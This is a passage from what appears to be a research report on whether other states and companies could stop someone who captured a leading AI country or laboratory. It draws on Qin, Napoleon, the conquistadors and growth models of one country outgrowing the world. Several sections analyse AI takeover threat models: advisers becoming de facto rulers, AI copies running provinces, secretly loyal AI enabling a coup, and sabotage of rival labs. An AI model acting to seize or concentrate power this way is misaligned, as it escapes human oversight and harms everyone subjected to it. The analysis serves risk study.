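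An alliance counted as balancing only if its members aimed it at the state that threatened to dominate all the others. A king who joined that state to defeat a hated neighbour was *bandwagoning*, or siding with the strongest power. Internal reforms, such as copying the leading state's army or tax system, also counted as balancing if a state made them in response to the same threat.

Balance-of-power theory failed when judged by outcomes alone, because one state came to dominate in case after case. Kaufman and colleagues therefore also checked whether other states had tried to balance against the dominant one but had been too weak or too late. Such attempts would support part of the theory, but not the polycentric objection, which requires resistance to succeed.

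Much of their explanation is that threatened states struggle to act together. Every threatened state gains if someone stops the would-be conqueror, but each would prefer the others to do it. A distant state may leave the fighting to the conqueror's neighbours, and a neighbour facing overwhelming force may submit in the hope of mild terms. Often several states look dangerous at once, so an alliance against one may help another to dominate. Copying a successful rival is also hard, because reforms that strengthen a state usually hurt powerful people inside it.

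How far a conqueror gets also depends on administration. A state that can tax and recruit from conquered land grows stronger with each victory, while one that must garrison every province may grow weaker. New states can also enter from outside, as Russia and the United States did when they moved in from the edge of the European system and helped to stop rising powers at its centre. Geography had no consistent effect. The sea hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, for example, but Rome used the Mediterranean as a transport route.

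Kaufman and colleagues chose these cases because they lay outside modern Europe, not at random, and some are famous because an empire arose in them. A few counterexamples can refute a universal law, but they do not show how often hegemony forms. Chase-Dunn and Zhai (2025), in *The Rise and Decline of U.S. Hegemony In Evolutionary Perspective*, claim more broadly that single powers have risen above the others in all complex and hierarchical systems of societies, though their title implies that such dominance also declines.

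The political scientist Daniel Nexon suggested in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009) that a weak version of balance-of-power theory might be worth saving. This version would separate the ways states balance from the prediction that power ends up balanced, as Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) explains. The theory still has defenders. In *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again*, Walt (2026) found nothing surprising in how other countries were reacting to Donald Trump's threats.

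Balancing may also come too late. According to Stuenkel (2015), in *Book review*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in 2008 that once power is concentrated beyond a certain threshold, the constraints on the leading state largely stop working. If so, states that wait until the danger is obvious may have waited too long, which is roughly what happened in ancient China.

### How Qin outlasted the alliances against it

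Between 656 and 221 BCE, several independent states in China made alliances, marked out borders and fought one another, much as European kingdoms later did. For about three centuries they behaved as Waltz's balance-of-power theory predicts. Chu, Qi, Jin, Wu and Wei each tried to dominate, but rivals or overexpansion brought each one down. Then Qin, a western state that had been weaker than the other great powers, conquered them all.

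Victoria Hui's 2004 article *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* traces Qin's rise to reforms that began in 356 BCE. Qin's rulers removed the nobility from government and appointed officials by merit. They set up a hierarchy of prefectures, counties, townships and villages through which the court could reach individual households. Every registered man received land, paid heavy taxes on what it produced and owed military service. In the three centuries before the reforms, Qin started 11 of the 161 wars that involved a great power. In the 135 years after them, it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of the 51.

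From the 330s BCE some diplomats urged the other states to unite, but Qin's 51 wars, out of a total of 95, provoked only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat Qin but didn't stop its rise. Its six main rivals were busy attacking one another in 27 of the 95 wars. They also had reason to be unsure which state to fear most, because Qi looked more dangerous than Qin for decades. Qin encouraged the others to turn on Qi, and an alliance crushed it in 284 BCE. By the time Qin was plainly the greatest threat, most of the states that might have stopped it had already suffered crippling defeats.

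Qin's rulers also lied and bribed. In 312 BCE they faced an alliance of Qi and Chu, each stronger than Qin. Qin's king promised Chu 600 *li* of territory (a li is about half a kilometre) for leaving the alliance, but handed over only six li after Chu left. In 247 BCE an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's forces back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. Wei's king dismissed him, and no effective alliance formed again.

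Qin had held about half the territory in the system since 257 BCE, and on paper its six rivals together could no longer match it, but it was still defeated ten years later. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only after the general's dismissal. Between 230 and 221 BCE Qin took the remaining states one at a time. Their well-organised governments made this easier, because Qin could turn each conquered state into new prefectures. The dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, but its successors used the same administrative system to rebuild the empire.

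At the start, Qin's rivals were independent and strong enough to resist. They lost because they recognised the threat late and could not maintain an alliance. Someone who had captured a state or an AI laboratory might similarly pass for an ordinary competitor while the others worried about someone who seemed more dangerous. But Qin needed more than a century to conquer its rivals, and they came close enough to stopping it in 247 BCE that one better decision at the court of Wei might have changed the outcome.

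### Why Napoleon failed

Napoleon is closer to the kind of captor at issue here, because he seized the French state in a coup in 1799 and then used it to subdue much of Europe. Earlier French kings and their Habsburg rivals had hired mercenaries, borrowed on terrible terms and sold public offices, which left them constantly near bankruptcy and unable to hold what they conquered. The French Revolution replaced these methods with conscription, national taxation and direct rule. Napoleon inherited this system and several times aligned most of Europe against a single isolated enemy. Hui judges that by 1810 Europe was close to being unified by conquest, as China had been.

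In 1812 Napoleon invaded Russia and lost most of his army. Prussia and Austria, which had both supplied troops for the invasion, changed sides in 1813. They joined Russia, Britain and Sweden to defeat him at Leipzig and force him to abdicate in 1814. When he returned in 1815, another coalition beat him at Waterloo.

Scholars disagree about whether this was balancing. Critics of the theory, such as John Vasquez, argue that Napoleon defeated himself by expanding too far. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and allies too, so the important question is why Qin could do this and Napoleon could not.

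One reason Qin succeeded where Napoleon failed is that France's innovations were revolutionary and immediately alarmed the rest of Europe, while Qin's were more thorough versions of reforms its neighbours had already tried. Napoleon also depended on allies for about half of the 600,000 troops he took to Russia. Qin raised an army of the same size from its own population to invade Chu, even though France alone had about 25 million people and all the Chinese states together had perhaps 20 million. Because Napoleon needed defeated countries as allies, he could not cripple them, and Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies. Qin slaughtered defeated troops in large numbers so that its enemies could not recover. Britain was also rich enough to lure Napoleon's allies away with money.

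A modern usurper who still needed foreign partners, or reluctant officers and officials, would share Napoleon's weakness, but one who could replace them with obedient AI systems would be closer to Qin's position.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet test of August 1949. This monopoly seems to be one of the closest precedents for the overwhelming technological lead that Aschenbrenner expects from AI. Yet during those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb.

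The monopoly was weaker than it sounds. According to figures that the American government later declassified, the stockpile grew as follows:

| Year | American nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

A large team needed about two days to assemble an early American atomic bomb, and only a few dozen aircraft could carry one. In 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army might meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. The United States had cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, so it could hardly have occupied the Soviet Union.

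American leaders also had little wish to conquer other countries. Some officers and public figures proposed a preventive war, or an ultimatum backed by the bomb, but President Truman rejected the idea for moral as well as political reasons. In 1946 his government offered to place atomic energy under international control, on terms that the Soviet Union refused. Historians differ on how much this restraint, and how much the small size of the arsenal, explains why the United States did not turn its atomic monopoly into global control.

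The United States also could not keep the technology to itself. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs to Moscow. Shortly before the Soviet test, American intelligence still thought it would most likely happen in 1953. By pimpale's narrower standard, which requires stopping others from catching up, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage, or at least never used one.

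The episode is good evidence that a revolutionary weapon does not bring control without enough weapons, delivery systems and occupying forces. It is weaker evidence about what someone determined to rule could do. Truman answered to voters who wanted their soldiers home, a constraint that a usurper or a misaligned AI would not face. The stockpile was also growing quickly by the end of the monopoly, so a monopoly lasting until 1953 would have given the United States more leverage.

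### The Spanish conquests

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The empire had perhaps ten million people, but an epidemic had recently swept through it and two brothers had fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who had said he came in peace. The Spanish ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and took him hostage. His army held back, and Pizarro gave orders through him for months before having him killed.

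The Spanish then allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and installed another emperor, Manco Inca, as a puppet. Manco escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco, and his support dwindled. The Spanish spent years fighting one another as well as the Incas, and did not finish extending their control over the empire until 1572, forty years after they captured Atahualpa in an afternoon.

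Peoples without a single ruler could be much harder to conquer. The Mapuche of southern Chile lived under many local chiefs who joined forces in wartime, so the Spanish could not capture one ruler as they had captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. The Mapuche killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in 1553, learned to fight on horseback, and after a victory in 1598 drove the Spanish out of their towns south of the Biobío River. They stayed independent until Chile conquered them in the second half of the nineteenth century. The Itza Maya, in what is now northern Guatemala, held out until 1697, more than 170 years after Hernán Cortés first passed through their territory.

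This contrast supports the polycentric objection and fits Hui's observation that organised states are easier to absorb whole. But centralisation is only part of the explanation. The Itza had a king and an island capital, and dense forest and distance probably protected them more than their political system did. Neither people's land offered anything like the silver of Peru or Mexico, so the Spanish had less reason to persist. The world today has many centres, but most countries are more like the Inca Empire than the Mapuche, because whoever controls the top can give orders to everyone below.

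### The conquistadors as a precedent for AI takeover

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, drew a lesson from these events in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. He was answering the assumption that an AI starting in one laboratory, with little money or equipment, would need godlike powers to take over because it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He later summarised this assumption in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*.

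Kokotajlo replies that conquest is largely diplomacy. People obey a ruler partly because they expect others to obey, so a newcomer has to seem a better choice than the other claimants. The newcomer can defeat them one at a time, gaining allies for the next fight with each victory. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, many of them from Tlaxcala, a city that resented the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them too.

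Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. Afonso usually had about 1,000 soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally take over a large region with technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents'. An AI might therefore not need a new kind of weapon. He imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers.

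The most common objection is that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox and other European diseases killed much of the population of the Americas, and in Peru an epidemic arrived before Pizarro. Kokotajlo answers that in Mexico smallpox broke out only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso had no help from disease. He accepts that epidemics caused disorder which the Spanish could exploit. The lesson might then apply only to a small force that attacks during an upheaval. That is a substantial restriction, although rapid progress in AI could itself cause an upheaval.

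Kokotajlo may also underrate the Spaniards' technology. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had steel, horses or gunpowder, and their foot soldiers had little time to learn how to stop cavalry. But he notes that many of the Spaniards in Mexico exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that Cortés's force was nearly destroyed several times. He also doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Spanish had an advantage in experience, since they had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before and the Aztecs and Incas had not.

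Local allies complicate the precedent. Some people in the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that native peoples wanted help against the strongest power in their region, and that the Spanish at first ruled mainly through existing elites and tribute systems. Tlaxcala allied with the Spanish to balance against the Aztec Empire, and this worked, because the empire fell. But the Tlaxcalans misjudged which power would be the greater danger afterwards. A government today could make the same mistake by accepting a captor's help against a rival it already feared.

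Afonso's case supports a narrower claim than the other two. He took ports but left the empires behind them standing, so his conquests are a poor precedent for ruling the world's governments and a better one for controlling a few places that everyone else's trade has to pass through.

Successful conquests are also more likely to be noticed than failed ones. Kokotajlo chose Cortés and Pizarro because he knew they had won, though he says he found Afonso by predicting that a third example would exist. When asked about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. These expeditions never met an empire to conquer, so they provide little evidence about the chance of winning once fighting starts, but they do show that a bold small force could easily die before it gained its first ally.

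### Where the precedents stop

No empire ever ruled everyone, though one might have been expected to if every conquest provides the means for the next. A participant in the same discussion estimated that large pre-industrial empires rarely grew beyond about 60 million people. The Mongol Empire reached about 110 million and split within a generation. Kokotajlo attributes these limits to messages taking longer to arrive and loyalty weakening as an empire spreads.

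An AI captor might not face the limits that earlier rulers did. A king has to send out governors who may rebel, and his heirs may fight over the throne. An AI could put a copy of itself in each province or company, and the copies could confer within seconds. No earlier captor could do this, so the size at which old empires stopped growing is weak evidence of where an AI would stop. However, the copies would share weaknesses, so a method that exposed or disabled one copy might work on all of them.

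No past system of states covered the whole world. When a conqueror overran the centre of Europe, states on its edge could grow strong enough to intervene. Today every state belongs to the system, so no undiscovered power can arrive to restore the balance. On the other hand, no government would be as ignorant of its attacker as the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who had apparently heard nothing of Cortés kidnapping the Aztec emperor, even eleven years after the Aztec capital fell. If anyone noticed the capture of a state or laboratory today, the news would reach every other capital within hours.

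Infighting among the attackers does not necessarily save the other centres. Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him and absorbed the survivors into his own army. Pizarro's followers fought a civil war during the conquest of Peru, but the Incas still could not drive them out.

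## Growth models of one country or company outgrowing the rest

Qin and Napoleon had to fight their rivals, but someone who captured the country with the best AI might not have to, if that country's economy then grew so fast that the others were tiny by comparison. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, lists this as one of four ways a power with superintelligence might come to dominate the world. The others are stopping other countries from building powerful AI, inventing weapons that change the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, and taking the solar energy that misses the Earth.

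The three researchers think that a coup in the leading AI country, currently the United States and possibly China later, could let its leaders control the rest of the world. Davidson goes further and suggests that such a coup might well be the best first step for anyone who wants to rule the world. If he is right, an easy first capture is much more dangerous than the polycentric objection implies.

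The argument depends on how far ahead the captured country already is, since a coup does not create a lead. Finnveden argued in an online discussion that any AI that makes a coup possible must already be very capable, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race, and people who had seized their own government would probably be willing to do it. He conceded that this reasoning fails if the race is very tight. The report accepts that if the coup's leaders held only one state, outsiders could stop them from making their rule permanent, though treaties against interference might hinder outsiders.

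### Why a larger economy could pull away

Davidson examined the economic route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), which he describes as speculative. He starts from the fact that modern growth has been roughly exponential, with output doubling about every 30 years. Economies that grow exponentially at the same rate keep their relative sizes. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and if their growth rates are equal it will still be eight times as large in a century.

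Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Davidson here means AI and robots that can do both mental and physical work, could change this. A country could spend its output on building more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more of them. The growth rate would then keep rising, a pattern called superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with this equation for an economy that neither trades nor shares technology:

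Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is the economy's output at the start, t is the time since then, and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. When t reaches 1/(k × Y0), the bottom of the fraction becomes zero and output becomes infinite. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the equation can only describe growth before physical limits slow it.

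When growth accelerates, a small initial lead can become enormous. Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than a follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3%, the follower would need 14 years to reach the leader's present size. If both follow the same accelerating path, the follower stays 14 years behind, but economies grow far more in 14 years than they did before. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

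In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill use similar reasoning to suggest that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. But the American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, which is three doublings, and Britain is not 90 years behind in technology. The American economy is larger mainly because the country has more people, and the two countries use much the same inventions. A larger economy gains a technological lead only if it develops technology that the smaller one can't get, and Davidson is least confident in this part of the argument.

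### Why the threshold is half of world output

Countries trade, so the economies that matter in this model are trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose it tried to go it alone while everyone else traded freely with one another. Setting k at 1 and world output at 1, the equation gives the following results, in arbitrary units of time:

| Time | Bloc that starts at 0.75 | Country that starts at 0.25 | Country's share of the total |
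|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.29 | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 1.25 | 12 | 0.36 | 3% |
| 1.33 | grows without limit | 0.375 | close to zero |

A country with a quarter of world output loses to a united rest of the world: it keeps growing, but its share of output becomes insignificant. It would need more than half of world output to win, and would also struggle to reach that share by bargaining. As Davidson points out, a country whose share will shrink to nothing without trade is in no position to demand terms that raise it, and the United States has not traded its way to a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

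This result supports the polycentric objection, provided the other countries unite. If they split into closed blocs, as Qin's rivals in effect did, the leader only has to be larger than the biggest bloc. In the example, everyone also has the same technology at the same time. If better AI made the leader's k more than three times everyone else's, a country with a quarter of world output would outgrow the rest of the world combined.

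Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly carry the United States past half of world output before the contest begins. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Davidson applies the same eightfold increase to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because multiplying the American share itself by eight would give an impossible 200%. That ratio is now 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, giving the United States about 73% of world output (he rounds it to 70%). China now produces about a fifth of world output, a ratio of 1 to 4, which would become 8 to 4 and give it two thirds.

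The arithmetic is correct, but the analogy is weak because it rests on one country and the 400 years he counts began more than two centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Britain also started with a tiny share of world output and never came near half. Its history shows that a technological leader can multiply a small share, but not that a country with a quarter of the world's output can take most of the rest. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a White House paper, also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution and says the Trump administration is preparing for American dominance in AI. This is some evidence that a government might want such an outcome.

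A bloc could pass the threshold more easily. By Davidson's figures, the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%) together produce just over half of world output. But whoever seized the American government might not keep these allies, and losing Australia alone would bring the bloc below half. If the seizure were open, the United States would probably start with only its own quarter of world output and face neighbours with a new reason to trade among themselves.

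### Self-sufficiency and the fear of being next

No country can make everything it needs for growth. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows. Davidson replies that isolation hurts both sides. If a break in trade cut every economy to a third of its size, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could use that advantage to negotiate a deal that spared everyone the loss and still let it outgrow the others, or it could withdraw from trade gradually. If output doubled at least once a year, a temporary loss might seem small.

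The reply assumes that both sides lose about equally. A country that makes AI but imports the equipment for making chips could lose more than its rivals, and would then fall below half. Even an equal loss would give everyone else more time, because in Davidson's equation an economy cut to a third of its size takes three times as long to reach the point where growth runs away.

The members of a winning bloc might also worry about what came next. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal part of the economy. If 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this might refuse to join the first bloc. He offers four reasons why people might join anyway:

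- They may simply take the risk, as people who stage coups do.
- A common ideology may hold the bloc together.
- AI may let members make binding promises never to split.
- The bloc may be a single country whose government can prevent a split.

He finds the points about ideology and government the most convincing. The point about government would apply to a usurper who firmly controlled one large country and would not need to persuade 51 people of anything.

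### Whether other countries could copy the leader

Davidson considers technological diffusion the strongest objection. The leader has to invent each new technology, while the others can buy it, copy it or steal it. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt methods that already existed. AI itself has spread this way. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing that performance improved with more computing time, and Davidson thinks that this announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their models on the answers that a leading model gives to paying customers, and can take apart any robot or chip that they manage to buy. (How quickly rival AI developers catch up is something researchers have measured directly.)

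Ordinary business would spread the technology even if nobody stole anything. AI would supply abundant mental work, which is most valuable when combined with factories, machines, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson's example is an American AI system that tells workers in a German factory how to build better robots. American AI companies would compete fiercely for such contracts. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation, and so on. Germany could also tax the output.

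The American government could forbid these sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors. Each sale benefits the American company and the foreign buyer but leaves the United States as a whole with a smaller share of future world output. Preventing diffusion therefore takes a government that is willing to make its own citizens poorer for a time and able to make every company obey. Davidson doubts that the United States currently has such a government. He adds that cutting off other democracies to dominate them would offend many Americans.

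A coup could remove these obstacles. A small group that had seized power might want dominance for its own sake, and with obedient AI systems running the government and much of the economy, it could block any sale that helped foreigners catch up. Davidson names this as one of two likely ways a country might try to outgrow the rest. The other is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips to leave authoritarian countries behind.

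This matters for the polycentric objection because disagreement inside the leading country helps protect other countries. Its companies want to sell, its voters want cheap goods, and its officials have different goals. Capture could end that protection. However, it would not by itself take back technology that had already spread, or the factories that American companies had already helped build in Germany, so someone who captured the country late in the process would have much less to withhold.

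### Whether a lead of months could be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the essay on the conquistadors discussed in the previous section, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. In a discussion under Forethought's post, he argued that if AI made one country's progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need about as long as before to buy a product, take it apart and work out how to make it. By then it would be obsolete. He also expected leaks to become rarer, since AI systems would replace the human researchers whom spies recruit.

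Kokotajlo concluded that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough lead in AI (certainly if the lead were years, perhaps if it were months) and the others neither attacked nor blockaded it. He suggested that China, or possibly even Israel, could do so with a six-month lead, though he thought the United States would probably catch up with Israel quite fast if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power. Assuming no attack or blockade is generous, because the polycentric objection expects both.

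Kokotajlo (2019) had made a similar argument years earlier in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, using historical cases to argue that one project could win even without a sudden leap in AI. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of the key arguments had an important flaw. The review also suggests that nobody gained a decisive advantage during the Industrial Revolution because spies and imitators had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from, while an AI company might need to guard its ideas for only a few years or months.

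Davidson first replied that if AI makes inventing 100 times faster, it should make copying 100 times faster too, since a copier starts with clues that the inventor lacked. But he was assuming that the followers would have powerful AI of their own or rent the leader's, while Kokotajlo assumed that for months only one side would have superintelligence. Davidson accepted that under Kokotajlo's assumptions the gap could be very large. He estimated that six months at the speed of progress in *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. Germany might then be unable to copy American products in time.

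Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about how much could happen in the physical world during those months. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to run out eventually, after which the followers will reach roughly the same level. If factories still have years of growth ahead at that point, the followers can catch up. Kokotajlo expects software and industrial growth to overlap, so that the leader already owns more than half of the productive economy that matters by the time the others have comparable AI. He said he was extremely unconfident in his picture of this industrial growth.

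To equal the rest of the world's combined output within a six-month lead, an economy with a quarter of world output would have to triple, doubling about every four months. One with 0.5%, roughly Israel's share, would have to grow about 200-fold, doubling about every three and a half weeks. These rough estimates assume no growth elsewhere, which favours the leader.

Estimates based on existing technology imply much slower growth. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The industrial explosion*, argue that fully automated robot factories could reproduce themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how fast an economy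 could grow if it needed no human workers and reinvested all its output in building more capacity. Such an economy would double roughly every year, or every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

At one doubling a year, a six-month lead would raise a country from 25% of world output to about 32%. A two-year lead would quadruple its production, as Binder notes, and raise its share to about 57%, just past Davidson's threshold. Binder also finds that the first doubling would take several years, because the world has few robots or the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. Binder assumes no new technology, whereas Kokotajlo's case rests on superintelligence inventing much faster ways to build. Kokotajlo thinks the chance that it could design and build something like self-replicating nanomachines in under three months is above 5% but below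 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

Existing companies might also slow the leader down. Davidson argued that a firm such as ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait six months and deal with the second-best AI developer. Kokotajlo answered that a superintelligent competitor could buy the firm, steal its data, bribe its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson thought working around ASML would still take many months. He was more impressed by the suggestion that the leader might sabotage its rivals' AI projects and keep its monopoly for years. Sabotage would make outgrowing the world far easier, but it would give up the plan's main attraction, which is that the leader doesn't have to attack anyone.

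### Whether one company could do it

Davidson considers it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for favourable rules, or by sabotaging competitors. AI would by then do nearly all mental work, so the company would control nearly all of it. But it would own very few of the factories, machines and buildings that production also needs.

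Davidson puts the world's physical capital at about $400 trillion, four times annual world output. No company could buy most of that, so it would have to build capital that reproduces itself. He supposes that the company starts with $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. It would need nine doublings to exceed the world's current total, which would bring it to $512 trillion. At one doubling a month, this would take the nine months available. At one doubling a year, his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would take nine years, and at Binder's figure of 20 months per doubling it would take 15 years. The rest of the world would also be building capital during those years, which would raise the target.

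Davidson originally bet against monthly doublings for this reason. He later added a note saying that he had counted from the wrong point, and should have considered how fast the company can build once AI has finished rapidly improving its own software, since that is when competitors can begin to match it. By then the company would have much better AI than at the moment of AGI, and would have had longer to experiment with robots. He now finds the scenario more plausible, although in the discussion he still expected the company to fail. In one version he thought relatively likely, the company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and robots that at first double every month. It would need 11 doublings in those six months, so the doubling time would soon have to fall well below a month.

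A company has one advantage over a country, since its managers can refuse any sale that would help others catch up, but it is also subject to a government. Davidson expects that government to have strong national security reasons to intervene, because factories on this scale could make weapons. The company would have to hold it off by lobbying, filing lawsuits and making officials dependent on its services. A chief executive who had already used secretly loyal AI to take over the state would not face this problem and could draw on the whole country's resources, so the coup and the growth scenario are more dangerous together than either is alone.

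### Resources beyond the Earth

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would dwarf every other economy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists races to grab such resources among the challenges that rapid AI progress could bring.

It is unclear whether space would help a country become dominant or only help it stay dominant. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only about 60% of the new resources, especially if the others saw what was at stake. Davidson leaves open whether the first to arrive could take nearly everything. But even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent. A country with 90% of world output would normally lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system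 by then, the others could never match its resources.

### What the model leaves out

Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention, which is the largest omission when judging whether other centres of power could stop a captor. His model shows who would win if everyone only traded and built, but other states could blockade the leader, sabotage its data centers or rely on their nuclear weapons. When a critic raised nuclear deterrence, Davidson agreed that he should have addressed it, but he argued that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead that would probably overcome a nuclear deterrent at some point.

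Rivals would have time to notice growth at the speeds Binder calculates. Mines, power stations and robot factories are hard to hide, and even if its output doubled every year, a country would need years to pass half of world output. It is less clear that rivals would want to respond. Outgrowing other countries breaks no international rule and involves no invasion that would clearly call for resistance. For most of the process, foreign companies and consumers would get richer by trading with the leader. Rivals would be alarmed by an openly announced coup, but if the coup were covert, they would see the growth that followed as ordinary economic success.

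The model also depends on an acceleration that most economists do not expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists on average gave a 14% probability to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which robots can do every task in an autonomous factory and AI matches highly competent chief executives. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that, in the same study, the median economist expected American growth in that scenario to be 3.3% a year by 2030 and 3.5% by 2050, while AI experts expected 3.7% and 5.3%. In a RAND growth model for 2025 to 2045, AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to annual growth. That is a large increase by historical standards, but the economy would still take more than a decade to double.

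Economists therefore doubt both that very capable AI will arrive and that it would cause explosive growth. Even when told to assume its arrival, they forecast growth at which one doubling takes about 20 years, so the nine doublings in Davidson's company case would take about 180. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, reviews the economic theory and finds that a broad range of growth models predict explosive growth if machines can fully replace human labour. Binder thinks that most economists have avoided the question by denying that premise. The survey forecasts suggest a further disagreement about whether factories that could run without people would multiply quickly, since construction time, regulations and shortages could slow them down.

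## Measurements of how concentrated frontier AI is and how fast rivals catch up

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about what a country could do with a six-month lead in AI. Estimates from 2026 put the American lead over China at roughly two to nine months, depending on the test and the method, so a lead of about that size already exists. Today's AI is much weaker than the AI they had in mind, but the figures still show who could respond if someone captured a leading developer and how long the others might need to catch up.

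### Where the most capable models come from

Three American companies make the most capable AI models on sale. In June, Anthropic held three of the top four places on a benchmark of real-world work tasks run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. Artificial Analysis's November report, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. The order changes with the tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance, but found it poor at software engineering.

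The United States leads in frontier AI, and China is second. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model at the top of this index since 2023 came from the United States. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global (2026).

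Very few countries besides the United States and China have the computing power to build a frontier AI model with their own resources. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, the groups of chips that train and run AI models. China had 15% and all other countries shared the remaining 10%, though these figures are more than a year old. Segal doubts that middle powers such as Japan, India and the European Union can gain control of their own AI. If AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, those countries may never catch up.

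Governments also depend on the companies' knowledge. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. If someone captured one of a country's leading laboratories, the government would therefore probably need another laboratory's help to respond.

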